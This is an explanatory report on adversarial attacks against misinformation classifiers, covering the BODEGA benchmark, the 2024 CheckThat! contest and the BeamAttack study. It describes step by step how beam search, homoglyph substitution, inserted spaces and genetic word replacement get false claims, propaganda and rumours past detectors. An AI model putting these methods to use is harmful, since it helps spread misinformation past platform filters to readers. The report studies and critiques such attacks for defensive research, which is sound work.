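Koenders and colleagues expect readers to notice the misspellings and the words that don't fit, and to recognise many of the altered statements as false, though they didn't test this with readers. One altered statement reads "TrOmp hsut down American airportA on 4 Jul 201B". At least four of its nine words are damaged, and the year is unreadable. TextBugger altered a much smaller share of the words in long film reviews, but in a short statement even a few edits are conspicuous.

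Replacing whole words causes a different problem. Another altered statement is about the death of "Hollywood Action Star Christelle Chan", presumably in place of Jackie Chan. The statement is still false, so the attack counts as a success, but it is useless to somebody who wanted to spread a rumour about Jackie Chan. In a film review, an edit that keeps the correct label usually keeps the message as well. But a false statement can become a quite different one and still be false, so an unchanged label is weak evidence that the attacker's message has survived.

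Koenders and colleagues also advise platforms against blocking posts for some users or ranking them lower, because the posts stay on the site and their authors could keep editing them until the restriction lifts. The experiments didn't compare ways of handling posts, so they don't support this advice. After a platform deletes a post, its author can also edit the text and post it again.

### The same edit, counted in opposite ways

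CheckList replaces names, places and numbers, which is almost the same edit as Zhou and colleagues' fact distortion. It flipped at most 20% of the labels on any of the three detectors, and only 2% on Flair. Koenders and colleagues count an unchanged label as a failed attack, which makes the detectors look robust, while Zhou and colleagues count it as the detector's failure. Both are right, because changing a name usually makes a true statement false but leaves a false statement false. A detector that checks no facts and whose output doesn't depend on names will therefore do badly on Zhou and colleagues' test and well on Koenders and colleagues'.

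Nobody can rank Fakebox, Ali and colleagues' networks and Koenders and colleagues' detectors by robustness, partly because an unchanged label counts against Fakebox but in favour of the others. The texts also range from single sentences to whole articles, and Fakebox has no success rate to compare. The studies show that Fakebox overlooked changed facts in the examples tried, and that existing attack programs could get most short false statements past three detectors. It is unknown how many of those statements would still have deceived a reader.

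## BODEGA: a common test for misinformation classifiers

Przybyła and colleagues created BODEGA (Benchmark for Adversarial Example Generation in Credibility Assessment) to let researchers compare attacks and classifiers directly, which the early tests of fake-news detectors don't allow. It runs eight published attacks against the same classifiers on the same texts, and scores each attack by combining how often it changes the classifier's label with how much of the original text it preserves.

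### Texts, classifiers and attacks

Each of the four tasks has a training set and a separate set of about 400 texts to attack. The attack sets are small because some attacks take a long time to run. The average lengths in the table come from a later paper, *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024).

| Task | Training texts | Texts to attack | Non-credible (all texts) | Average length |
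|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 60,235 | 400 | 50% | 709 words |
| Propaganda | 12,675 | 416 | 29% | 24 words |
| Fact checking | 172,763 | 405 | 51% | 41 words |
| Rumours | 8,694 | 415 | 33% | 320 words |

In the rumour task, the classifier is trained on threads about five events, including the Boston marathon bombings. The threads used for the attacks all concern a sixth event, the 2015 shooting at the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. The classifier therefore has to judge posts about an event that was not in its training data, as a platform's filter would during breaking news.

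The victim models are the small recurrent network from the "Despite" example (BiLSTM), BERT, and two versions of Google's language model Gemma. Some are not very accurate even without an attack. BERT has an F1 score of 0.94 on fact checking, but 0.75 on news and rumours and 0.64 on propaganda. BiLSTM scores only 0.49 on propaganda, so some of the labels that an attack flips on that task were already wrong.

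The eight attacks come from OpenAttack, a software library similar to TextAttack. Five of them are DeepWordBug, TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE. Genetic and SememePSO search for combinations of word replacements, Genetic with a genetic algorithm and SememePSO with a particle swarm. SCPN paraphrases the whole text with a neural network trained on sentences machine-translated between English and Czech. DeepWordBug is the only attack that misspells words, because TextBugger is not included.

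BODEGA allows attackers grey-box access and unlimited queries, which is a generous assumption. Przybyła and colleagues set no limit because services differ in how many queries they permit, and because an attacker with the training data could build a substitute classifier and query that instead. They record the average number of queries per text, but it doesn't affect the score.

### How the score works

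For an original text x and an altered text x′, the score is the product of three numbers:

BODEGA score = Flip(x, x′) × Meaning(x, x′) × Characters(x, x′)

*Flip* is 1 if the classifier's label changed and 0 if it didn't. An attack's overall score is the average over all the texts in the attack set, so every failed attempt counts as zero.

The *meaning* score comes from BLEURT, a neural network that estimates how close two sentences are in meaning. It was originally built to grade computer-generated text, such as machine translations, against a human-written reference. Its training included contradictions, so it should detect when a small edit, such as an added "not", reverses a sentence's meaning. BLEURT compares single sentences, so for longer texts BODEGA splits both versions into sentences, pairs each sentence with its closest match in the other version, and averages the results.

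*Characters* measures how much of the spelling survives:

Characters(x, x′) = 1 − d(x, x′) / max(|x|, |x′|)

Here d is the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. |x| is the number of characters in x.

One successful attack on BiLSTM changed "homes" to "houses" in a sentence about hurricane damage in Puerto Rico. The edit distance is 2, because the change replaces the m with a u and inserts an s. The original sentence has 198 characters and the altered one has 199, so the character similarity is 1 − 2/199 = 0.99. The paper doesn't report the BLEURT value for this pair, but if it were 0.95, the score would be 1 × 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.94. If the attack hadn't changed the label, the score would have been 0.

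The results for SCPN show why BODEGA needs its similarity terms. SCPN flipped 82% of the labels on news articles, second only to BERT-Attack, with about 12 queries per article. But it had in effect replaced the articles with different texts, which kept only 2% of the characters and scored 0.09 for meaning, so its BODEGA score on news is 0.00.

### Why there is no limit on changes

Most earlier studies set a minimum similarity and reported how far the classifier's accuracy fell. That drop depends heavily on the minimum chosen, as Morris and colleagues showed with TextFooler. Przybyła and colleagues add that no single minimum would suit all four tasks, and that nobody knows how many words can be swapped in a news article before it loses its credibility. They therefore require an attack to flip the label, and score it by how similar the altered text is to the original.

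This avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but it hides the difference between an attack that rarely works and one that damages the text. DeepWordBug on news and BERT-Attack on rumours both scored 0.25. DeepWordBug flipped a third of the labels and left the articles almost intact, while BERT-Attack flipped nearly two thirds but damaged the meaning much more, at least by BLEURT's estimate. Someone who needs one convincing fake would choose differently between them from someone who wants to get many posts through, so it is useful to look at the three components separately.

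The character term also favours some edits for reasons that have little to do with quality. Replacing "homes" with "houses" lowers the score less than replacing it with "dwellings", even in a sentence where both mean the same, because "houses" shares most of its letters with "homes". The same replacement also lowers the score more in a 24-word sentence than in a long article, because the formula divides by the length of the text.

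### Results by task

The table gives the scores for the setting where the attacks could alter any text in the attack set and any change of label counted as a success. Each score is an average over the four classifiers.

| Attack | News | Propaganda | Fact checking | Rumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | **0.56** | 0.46 | **0.57** | **0.25** |
| Genetic | 0.38 | **0.49** | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| PWWS | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
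| TextFooler | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| SememePSO | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| BAE | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| DeepWordBug | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| SCPN | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

BERT-Attack scored highest on every task except propaganda, where Genetic scored 0.03 higher but used 887 queries per sentence, compared with BERT-Attack's 76. Przybyła and colleagues attribute BERT-Attack's lead to its language model, which proposes words that fit the sentence, while Genetic relies on GloVe vectors and PWWS on a dictionary. That can't be the whole explanation, because BAE also takes its words from BERT and did far worse. Other differences between BAE and BERT-Attack, such as BAE's similarity filter, evidently matter a great deal.

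The next table breaks down the scores of BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug.

| Task | Attack | Labels flipped | Meaning | Characters | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | BERT-Attack | 90% | 0.63 | 0.97 | 910 |
| News | DeepWordBug | 33% | 0.78 | 1.00 | 391 |
| Propaganda | BERT-Attack | 72% | 0.69 | 0.91 | 76 |
| Propaganda | DeepWordBug | 26% | 0.79 | 0.96 | 27 |
| Fact checking | BERT-Attack | 83% | 0.72 | 0.95 | 153 |
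| Fact checking | DeepWordBug | 31% | 0.83 | 0.98 | 54 |
| Rumours | BERT-Attack | 62% | 0.42 | 0.94 | 860 |
| Rumours | DeepWordBug | 19% | 0.70 | 0.99 | 236 |

DeepWordBug kept the texts closest to the originals but flipped only 19–33% of the labels. (The paper's discussion gives 25% for news and 26% for fact checking, but those are the BODEGA scores.) Przybyła and colleagues conclude that some labels flip only if a whole word changes. Choosing misspellings at random also limits DeepWordBug. These percentages are averages across classifiers, which differed widely. On fact checking, DeepWordBug flipped more than half of the labels given by BiLSTM and BERT, but fewer than 10% of those given by either Gemma model.

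Attacks on long texts need many more queries. BERT-Attack can use hundreds of queries to rank an article's words before it replaces any of them. PWWS averaged 2,052 queries on news, and Genetic averaged 2,605 on rumours. On propaganda, where the texts are single sentences, every attack except Genetic needed fewer than 150.

### Why articles give way

Przybyła and colleagues list long inputs as one of the factors that make a classifier vulnerable to attack. A long article gives the attacker many words to try changing, and because articles are repetitive, few of the edits spoil the message.

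Jin and colleagues' fake-news classifiers resisted TextFooler better than BODEGA's news classifiers did, perhaps because they were far more accurate. BODEGA's have F1 scores of only 0.71 to 0.78. A classifier that is often wrong is probably also often close to its threshold, where a small change to the text can flip its label. But accuracy alone doesn't protect a classifier, since BERT-Attack flipped 77% of BERT's labels on fact checking, where BERT does very well.

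### Do rumour threads really resist?

Rumours had the lowest scores in the table. Przybyła and colleagues suggest that each post in a thread carries its own signs of whether the story is credible, so an attacker has to alter many posts. They also note that tweets are quite unlike BERT's training text, which makes it harder for BERT-Attack to find good replacements.

But their full results show that this resistance mostly disappears in the benchmark's targeted test, which includes only non-credible texts that the classifier had labelled correctly. This is the case that matters to someone spreading a rumour. Averaged over the four classifiers, BERT-Attack's success rate on rumours rises from 62% to 89% in this test, the highest of any task. It also rises on propaganda, from 72% to 84%, but falls from 90% to 85% on news and from 83% to 76% on fact checking. BERT-Attack changed the larger Gemma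 model's label for every rumour the model had caught.

The attacks must therefore have failed mostly on threads that the classifier had labelled as no rumour. Only about a third of the threads are rumours, so "no rumour" may be the classifier's default answer. If so, an attacker can restore the default by removing a few suspicious words, but has to add signs of a rumour to make an ordinary thread look like one. The caught rumours also seem to have been shorter. DeepWordBug's query count closely follows the number of words in a text, and it averaged 154 for the rumours that BiLSTM had caught, compared with 233 for all threads.

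Even in the targeted test, BERT-Attack's average score on rumours is only about 0.40, compared with 0.51 to 0.56 on the other tasks. The low score is due to BLEURT, which rated the altered threads' similarity in meaning to the originals at about 0.46. Przybyła and colleagues advise caution here, because tweets are as unusual an input for BLEURT as they are for BERT. The low scores therefore don't show that a platform's rumour filter is safe.

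Newer attacks have also made the untargeted scores out of date. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) extended an attack that follows several partly altered texts at once instead of only the best one, and can delete words as well as replace them.

| Task | Classifier | BERT-Attack | BeamAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
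| News | BiLSTM | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| News | BERT | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Rumours | BiLSTM | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| Rumours | BERT | 0.18 | 0.59 |

BeamAttack flipped all of BiLSTM's labels on rumours and 80% of BERT's, which shows that much of their apparent resistance was due to the older attacks being weak. But it needed many queries, about 3,800 per thread against BiLSTM and 10,600 against BERT.

On news, however, BeamAttack's improvement over BERT-Attack is almost entirely in the meaning score. Both attacks flipped at least 98% of BiLSTM's labels and kept 99% of the characters, but BERT-Attack scored 0.66 for meaning and BeamAttack 0.91. BeamAttack collects several altered texts that fool the classifier and submits the one with the highest BLEURT score. BODEGA also uses BLEURT to score meaning, so some of the gain may come from this selection and not from better rewriting. People who later read a sample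 of BeamAttack's altered claims judged that most had changed in meaning.

### Eighty examples read by hand

Przybyła and colleagues also read the 20 altered texts with the highest BODEGA scores in each task, taken from BERT-Attack's results against BiLSTM. They sorted these texts by how the edit had affected them.

| Effect of the edit | News | Propaganda | Fact checking | Rumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
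| Same meaning | 6 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Typo or punctuation | 0 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Grammar | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Small change of meaning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Change in a few minor sentences | 13 | – | – | 2 |
| Large change of meaning | 1 | 0 | 5 | 8 |

They count only the last row as failures and report that 66 of the 80 attacks (82.5%) kept the original meaning. That is generous, because the 66 include six texts whose meaning changed slightly and 15 in which a few sentences may have changed a lot, such as the article in which the fighting moved from east to south Aleppo. Only 45 of the 80 (56%) fall into the first three rows, where the edit affected at most spelling, punctuation or grammar. The 82.5% is better read as the share of texts whose original label is probably still correct.

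The propaganda task had no failures. Its classifier appears to depend on style, and even the clumsy edit "in their attempt to explained it away" flipped a label while leaving the meaning clear. In fact checking, eight of the 20 edits were typographic. One replaced a comma with a question mark in the evidence about a film director, which no reader would take as a change to the facts. But five others changed names, numbers or similar details that the claim depended on, such as a film's year from 1986 to 1987.

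Rumours had the worst result, with eight failures in 20. Replies in a thread seldom repeat the first post and often drift to other subjects, so if an edit distorts the original news, the rest of the thread does not correct it.

The sample shows BERT-Attack at its best, because Przybyła and colleagues chose roughly the top 5% of texts in each task by score. BiLSTM was also generally the easiest classifier to fool, so the attack could often succeed with very few edits. Texts with lower scores have presumably lost more of their meaning, so the 82.5% is weak evidence about the average successful attack. The 14 failures are more informative because they all had scores near the top, which shows that a high BODEGA score evidently doesn't guarantee that an attack on a fact checker or a rumour detector has worked.

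### Does similar text deserve the same label?

BODEGA assumes, without checking, that an altered text keeps its original label if it is very similar to the original text. Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, without which people would have to label every altered text again. How reasonable the assumption is depends on where the label comes from.

A news article gets its label from its outlet, so edits to the text can't change the label, and the similarity requirement only preserves the attacker's message. In fact-checking, an edit can change whether a claim is true. The character term scores changing 1986 to 1987 the same as changing a comma to a question mark, because each edit replaces one character. BLEURT is meant to distinguish such edits, but the example with the altered year still ranked in the top 20.

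BODEGA also counts an attack as successful when a classifier correctly updates its answer after such a change, so a fact checker that ignored the year would look more robust. The fact-checking scores therefore probably overstate how easy the classifiers are to fool, though the 20 examples can't show by how much.

Przybyła and colleagues tried two other automatic measures of similarity and found no clear evidence that either was better than BLEURT. They suggest weighting the parts of the score differently for different kinds of text, which would require a study of which changes people accept. Until then, they advise BODEGA users to read the altered texts as well as the scores. Przybyła, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*, chose fact checking for the human evaluation in a contest built on the benchmark, because even a small edit can change the correct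 label in that task.

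## The 2024 CheckThat! contest: high scores and changed meanings

In 2024, six research teams competed for the highest BODEGA score, and the two winning attacks were those that most often changed a text's meaning. The contest, called InCrediblAE, was part of the CheckThat! lab at CLEF, a conference where teams work on shared problems with shared data. The organisers, Przybyła and colleagues, scored every altered text automatically and then had people judge a sample.

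### The task

Each team attacked three classifiers in each of five domains, for a total of 15 tests. Four domains came from BODEGA. In the fifth, the classifier receives a tweet and a known false claim about COVID-19, and decides whether the tweet supports the claim. One such claim is that N95 masks block few virus particles because of their size. This set has only 1,130 training examples and 595 to attack. As in BODEGA, teams could see confidence scores and send unlimited queries, and a change of label in either direction counted as a success.

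The small recurrent network (BiLSTM) and BERT were available from the start. A week before the deadline, Przybyła and colleagues revealed a third victim, a RoBERTa model trained to resist attacks. They trained it on the normal data for one epoch (one pass through the data), ran BERT-Attack on the training texts, and trained it for another epoch on the originals plus the altered texts that had fooled it. They had enough computing power to attack only 6,000 of the 60,235 news articles in the training data.

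### Replacing words

Three teams replaced whole words. Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024*, chained several attacks, so that when one failed on a text, the program tried another. They began with BERT-Attack but changed how it ranks words. Their version tries 36 replacements for each word, where the original hides the word, and ranks words by the largest change any replacement causes in the victim's output. It replaces the top word, then the top two, and so on up to six or seven, trying more candidates in the later rounds. If the label still hasn't changed, the program switches to a genetic search. Against BERT on fact checking, this chain flipped 97% of the labels, compared with 78% for BERT-Attack with slightly adjusted settings.

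The official scores, however, match two other methods that OpenFact tried later. For news and rumours, the team replaced words with their neighbours among counter-fitted word vectors and used TextFooler as a backup. For the three domains with short texts, it used CLARE, an existing attack in which a masked language model can replace a word, insert a new one or merge two words into one. CLARE scored higher, but the team ran out of time to use it on long texts.

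He, Song and Massey (2024), in *Palöri at CheckThat! 2024 Shared Task 6*, tried to avoid the opposites that masked language models sometimes suggest, such as "hate" for "love". Their contest entry takes synonyms from GloVe vectors instead. But they built the synonym list from the vocabulary of film reviews, which lacks many of the words in news and tweets, so the program still uses a language model for those.

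The third team, TextTrojaners, used beam search, which keeps several partly altered texts in play at once.

### Beam search step by step

Most attacks that replace words are greedy. Guzman Piedrahita, Fazla and Krauter (2024), in *TextTrojaners at CheckThat! 2024*, point out that this can lead to more changes than necessary. Their attack has three settings: the beam size *k*, the branching factor *b* and the hypothesis count *h*. It works like this:

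1. Rank the words by their importance to the victim.
2. Hide the most important word and take the *b* words that RoBERTa considers most likely in its place. Each gives a new text. The program may also delete the word or leave it alone.
3. Send the new texts to the victim and keep the *k* texts with the lowest confidence in the original label.
4. Move to the next word and extend each of those *k* texts in the same way. This gives about *k* × *b* new texts, of which the program again keeps the best *k*.
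5. Continue until *h* texts have changed the label.
6. Submit the one that BLEURT rates closest in meaning to the original.

In this invented example, suppose a classifier labels "Officials shamefully ignored the crisis" as propaganda with confidence 0.92, and that *k* is 2, *b* is 3 and *h* is 1. Replacing "shamefully" with "quietly" lowers the confidence to 0.70, with "initially" to 0.74, and with "repeatedly" to 0.85. A greedy search would keep only the "quietly" version, while beam search keeps the "quietly" and "initially" versions and tries three replacements for "ignored" in each.

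| | overlooked | downplayed | dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials quietly … the crisis | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Officials initially … the crisis | **0.46** | 0.55 | 0.60 |

"Officials initially overlooked the crisis" scores below 0.5, so beam search succeeds after two replacements. Greedy search has reached only 0.58 and has to change a third word, but it has tested six altered texts, compared with nine for beam search.

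The real settings were much larger. In the easier tests, *k* was 10 and *b* was 30, or about 300 queries for each word after the first. Against the retrained RoBERTa on propaganda, *k* was 60 and *b* was 80, or about 4,800 queries per word. Returns diminish quickly as the beam widens. On 30 propaganda sentences, a beam of 10 took 531 queries per sentence and scored 0.44, while a beam of 100 took 16,500 queries and scored 0.55.

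### Changing characters

The other three teams mostly kept the original words but changed how they were written. Valle-Aguilera, Gutiérrez-Megías and colleagues (2024), in *SINAI at CheckThat! 2024*, used the simplest search of any team. Their program starts at the beginning of the text, replaces one random letter in a word with a homoglyph, and checks the victim classifier's label. If the label stays the same, the program restores the word and tries the next. If no single-word change works on a short text, it makes another pass and keeps each change as it goes. It deletes any one-character token it reaches, such as a quotation mark.

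Manchester Metropolitan University's team, MMU_NLP, also used homoglyphs but first ranked the words by importance. In *MMU NLP at CheckThat! 2024*, Roadhouse, Shardlow and Williams (2024) describe a program that makes up to 50 versions of an important word and tries those with the fewest changed letters first. If none flips the label, the program keeps the most damaging version and moves to the next word.

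In *TurQUaz at CheckThat! 2024*, Demirok, Mergen and colleagues (2024) combined homoglyphs with inserted spaces, as in "nat ural", and chose the edits with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts with 20 altered copies of the text, in which each word has a 10% chance of being changed. It ranks copies with fewer edits higher and gives a 1,000-point penalty to any copy that hasn't changed the label. It then keeps the better half, makes new copies by joining the beginning of one text to the end of another, and changes more words at random. It repeats this until a label flips, for up to ten generations. As described, the ranking doesn't use the victim's confidence, so the attack should also work on a service that returns only labels.

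Demirok and colleagues also asked the language model Llama 3 to paraphrase texts or to write adversarial examples directly. On fact checking, its paraphrases flipped 38% of BERT's labels but changed so much of the text that they scored only 0.07, compared with 0.74 for the genetic algorithm. This version of Llama 3 was a small 2024 model with eight billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence of what current models could do.

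### Two opposite rankings

Przybyła and colleagues ranked the teams by their average BODEGA score over the 15 tests. For a second ranking, they drew 100 successful attacks from each team and had people judge whether the altered text kept the meaning of the original, changed it or made no sense.

| Team | Main edits | Average BODEGA score | Meaning kept, according to judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFact | Words | 0.746 | 11% |
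| TextTrojaners | Words | 0.707 | 7% |
| TurQUaz | Homoglyphs and spaces | 0.486 | 62% |
| Palöri | Words | 0.478 | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | Homoglyphs | 0.385 | 96% |
| SINAI | Homoglyphs | 0.351 | 99% |

For comparison, BERT-Attack averaged 0.426 and DeepWordBug 0.268. The two rankings are nearly opposite, with a rank correlation of −0.89 (−1 would be an exact reversal).

The comparison is slightly unfair because the scores cover all 15 tests, while the judges saw texts from only one, the fact-checking test against the retrained RoBERTa. The next table gives the results for that test alone. Its last column multiplies the success rate by the share of successes that kept the meaning, to estimate the proportion of all texts that each team altered successfully without changing their meaning.

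| Team | BODEGA score | Labels flipped | Meaning (BLEURT) | Flipped with meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextTrojaners | 0.82 | 100% | 0.84 | 7% |
| OpenFact | 0.80 | 100% | 0.82 | 11% |
| TurQUaz | 0.71 | 100% | 0.75 | 62% |
| Palöri | 0.66 | 100% | 0.68 | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | 0.51 | 68% | 0.78 | 65% |
| SINAI | 0.44 | 50% | 0.89 | 50% |

The reversal is just as strong within this single test. But the judges' ranking is also incomplete because it ignores failed attacks. SINAI's edits almost never changed the meaning, but they flipped only half the labels, so MMU_NLP and TurQUaz did better overall.

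SINAI's position depends on which success rate is correct. Valle-Aguilera and colleagues report flipping 91.6% of the labels in this test, which would put them far ahead, but the organisers list 50%. The organisers also list only 43 queries per text, about one for each word, so the submitted run may have tried changing words only one at a time and skipped the second pass, in which the changes accumulate. If so, most of the SINAI texts that the judges saw differed from the originals by a single letter or punctuation mark, which would help explain the 99%.

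### Why the score missed the changes

Lewoniewski and colleagues examined some of their own altered texts and found that only about 15% of the changes fully preserved the meaning. About half introduced false information, as when "Teck was a professional athlete" became "Teck was a professional maid". Another quarter turned a statement into its opposite, as when "Grease did not have a soundtrack" became "Grease did include a soundtrack".

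Edits like these often change the correct label too, so the 100% success rates in the table probably include many cases in which the classifier's new answer was correct.

BLEURT missed much of this partly because BODEGA averages BLEURT scores over all the sentences in a text. OpenFact's texts had about six sentences on average. If five are unchanged and score close to 1, and the sixth scores 0.4, the average is still about 0.9. Lewoniewski and colleagues therefore argue that most of the full text's meaning survived. That is reasonable for a news article but not for fact checking, where changing the sentence that states the claim can reverse the label.

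He and colleagues add that BLEURT often gives a high score when a close synonym replaces a single word, whereas people consider the whole context. Homoglyphs and inserted spaces probably also disrupt BLEURT much as they disrupt the victim classifier. That would explain why BLEURT gave MMU_NLP's texts a lower score for meaning than TextTrojaners' texts, although judges thought that 96% of MMU_NLP's texts kept their meaning and 7% of TextTrojaners' did.

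### How far to trust the judges

The judges were six participants and six organisers. One of each judged every pair of texts, and another organiser settled disagreements. Przybyła and colleagues don't say whether participants ever judged texts from their own team. The two first judges agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, a measure on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. (Valle-Aguilera and colleagues give 0.59.)

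With 100 pairs per team, the margins of error are wide. The 95% confidence interval is 3% to 14% for TextTrojaners and 9% to 22% for Palöri, so the order of the three lowest teams could be due to chance, as could the order of the top two. But neither chance nor moderate disagreement between judges could plausibly explain the gap between 14% and 96%.

The choice of fact checking matters more, because it is the domain most sensitive to small edits. The instructions also told judges to count a changed name, year or place as a change of meaning. The leading attacks might have done much better on long news articles, but nobody judged the other four domains, so the contest doesn't show how often OpenFact's attacks preserve meaning in general.

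The judges also didn't say whether the correct label had changed. An edit to a minor detail in the evidence can change the meaning of the text without changing whether the claim is true. More than 11% of OpenFact's texts could therefore still deserve their original label.

Judges saw the original and altered texts together, with the differences highlighted. SINAI's 99% therefore shows that people who knew about an edit thought it preserved the meaning, but doesn't show that they would have overlooked it. This makes it doubtful that the result shows homoglyphs can deceive the eye, as Przybyła and colleagues suggest. Valle-Aguilera and colleagues also report that many of their successes on short texts came from deleting punctuation, so homoglyphs weren't the only cause.

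### The retrained RoBERTa

The third victim classifier was trained on BERT-Attack's examples, so BERT-Attack should have been less effective against it than against ordinary BERT. The table compares BERT-Attack's results on the two classifiers and adds those of TextTrojaners, the team that flipped the most labels overall.

| Domain | BERT-Attack on BERT | BERT-Attack on retrained RoBERTa | TextTrojaners on retrained RoBERTa | Queries per text (TextTrojaners) |
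|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 96% | 67% | 100% | 4,597 |
| Propaganda | 70% | 32% | 97% | 10,287 |
| Fact checking | 77% | 79% | 100% | 499 |
| Rumours | 44% | 41% | 87% | 15,458 |
| COVID-19 | 74% | 68% | 100% | 6,491 |

BERT-Attack did much worse on propaganda and news, but about as well as before on fact checking and rumours. The contest did not test RoBERTa without the extra training, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the training and how much from the model. TurQUaz's success rate on propaganda fell from 68% against BERT to 26% against the retrained model, although the extra training included no misspellings or homoglyphs. That suggests RoBERTa itself may account for some of the difference.

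Neither cause stopped the stronger attacks. TextTrojaners flipped nearly every label in four of the five domains, but often damaged the texts. On propaganda, their BLEURT score for preserving meaning was only 0.55, compared with 0.71 when the victim was BERT. They also used 15,458 queries per rumour thread, or about 6.4 million for all 415 threads. Fact checking took far fewer queries, and TurQUaz flipped every label there with an average of 91 per text.

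### BeamAttack after the contest

The TextTrojaners team published a longer study of its attack, BeamAttack, in 2025. In the contest paper, the team had presented the attack as new and wrote that, to its knowledge, nobody had used beam search in a grey-box attack. In the later paper, Fazla and colleagues describe it as an extension of a 2023 attack of the same name by Zhu, Zhao and Wu. The extended version adds the options to delete or skip a word and uses a different method, LIME, to rank words.

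LIME makes many copies of a text with different words changed, records the victim's output for each, and fits a simple model to estimate how much each word contributed across the copies. Each copy requires a query. LIME makes 5,000 copies by default, which Fazla and colleagues reduced to 500.

LIME's benefit was small and inconsistent. It raised the score against BERT on fact checking from 0.78 to 0.80, but increased the queries per text from 733 to 5,520. On rumours, it lowered the score against BERT from 0.69 to 0.54. Fazla and colleagues ended up using it in only three of the 15 tests.

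Fazla and colleagues give a success rate of "over 99%" in their abstract but 97.16%, or 6,503 successful examples, in the body of the paper. The lower figure is the share of all 6,693 attacks across the 15 tests that succeeded. Leaving out the rumour threads raises the rate to about 99%, but the abstract doesn't mention excluding them. The paper also says that BeamAttack outperforms all other methods against BiLSTM and BERT, but in its own table OpenFact has a higher BODEGA score against BERT in four of the five domains.

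Fazla and colleagues are more critical of the quality of the altered texts. Judges found that 7% kept their meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. Fazla and colleagues attribute the changed meanings to the replacements RoBERTa proposes. They suspect that deleting words caused much of the nonsense, though they didn't compare runs with and without deletion.

BeamAttack often reused the same replacements, inserting "facts" in 559 cases, "advertisement" in 488, "caps" in 301 and "nazis" in 137. In one rumour thread, it replaced several words of a Voltaire quotation with variations on "advertisement". These words are clearly not synonyms for the ones they replaced. The search selects whatever most lowers the victim classifier's confidence, so it finds words that the classifier associates with the other label.

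An attack that changes few words can still change what a text says. In one case, replacing a single word turned "Rage Against the Machine stopped being together" into "Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants". By the paper's count, just over a third of the successful attacks replaced only one word.

Fazla and colleagues suggest allowing fewer changes in part of speech, or filtering replacements by their similarity to the original word. The first wouldn't prevent "love" from becoming "hate", since both are verbs. The second addresses the problem more directly, but the attack would probably succeed much less often, as TextFooler did when Morris and colleagues made its similarity filters stricter.

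## Whether readers accept the altered text

Someone who spreads a false story has to get it past the filter and then make people believe it. The judges in the 2024 contest saw each altered text beside its original, so their verdicts don't show whether someone who saw only the altered text would have accepted it. Dyrmishi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a fake-news story from Ali and colleagues' 2021 study. The attack got the story past a detector by changing a few words, including names. The new version mentions "Slut Tower" and "Donald Hobo", presumably in place of Trump Tower and Donald Trump. Like the altered statement about Jackie Chan's death, the story no longer names the person it was meant to be about.

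### What 378 readers noticed

Dyrmishi and colleagues surveyed 378 adults, whom they recruited through LinkedIn, university networks and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They used the TextAttack library to run nine word-replacing attacks on classifiers of IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp reviews, and kept only texts of up to 50 words. Seven of the attacks appear earlier in this report. The other two are FGA, a faster version of an earlier genetic attack, and Kuleshov, a greedy search named after its first author.

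Each participant first read five altered and five unaltered reviews in random order. For each review, they chose a label (positive or negative), judged the grammar and clarity, and said whether a human had written the text or a computer had altered it. If they suspected a computer, they marked the words they thought it had changed. Participants then read four more altered reviews, were told how many words had been changed, and had to pick out that many. Finally, they compared those four reviews with the originals.

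| Attack | Correct label | Judged computer-altered | New grammar errors | Meaning kept (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 47.0% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 43.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 50.5% | 2.47 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 34.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 48.0% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 55.4% | 2.07 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 39.1% | 1.99 |
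| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 29.0% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 16.4% | 1.70 |
| All nine | 71.9% | 60.3% | 40.6% | 2.11 |
| Unaltered reviews | 88.8% | 21.4% | – | – |

Participants gave 28.1% of the altered reviews the wrong label. They also mislabelled 11.2% of the unaltered ones, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points. Of the attacks, CLARE added the fewest grammatical errors, but participants labelled its reviews little better than chance and gave it the joint lowest score for keeping the meaning.

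Readers suspected 60.3% of the altered reviews, nearly three times the rate for unaltered ones. The questionnaire probably raised that figure by telling participants that a program had replaced words in some of the texts, which put them on their guard. The amount of alteration probably raised it too, because suspicion rose with the share of changed words, and Dyrmishi and colleagues spread that share evenly up to 40% (20% for FGA and IGA). Attacks on long texts usually change a far smaller share, as BERT-Attack did with fake-news articles.

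Participants who suspected a review had been altered found 45.3% of its changed words. If we count participants who suspected nothing as having found none, the share falls to roughly 27%, close to the 30% that readers noticed in TextBugger's user study. When participants knew how many words to look for, they found 52.4%, compared with a little under a fifth for random guessing.

Readers thought a computer had altered 86.8% of the altered reviews whose meaning was "not clear", but only 25.5% of those whose meaning was "very clear". The second rate was not much higher than for unaltered reviews.

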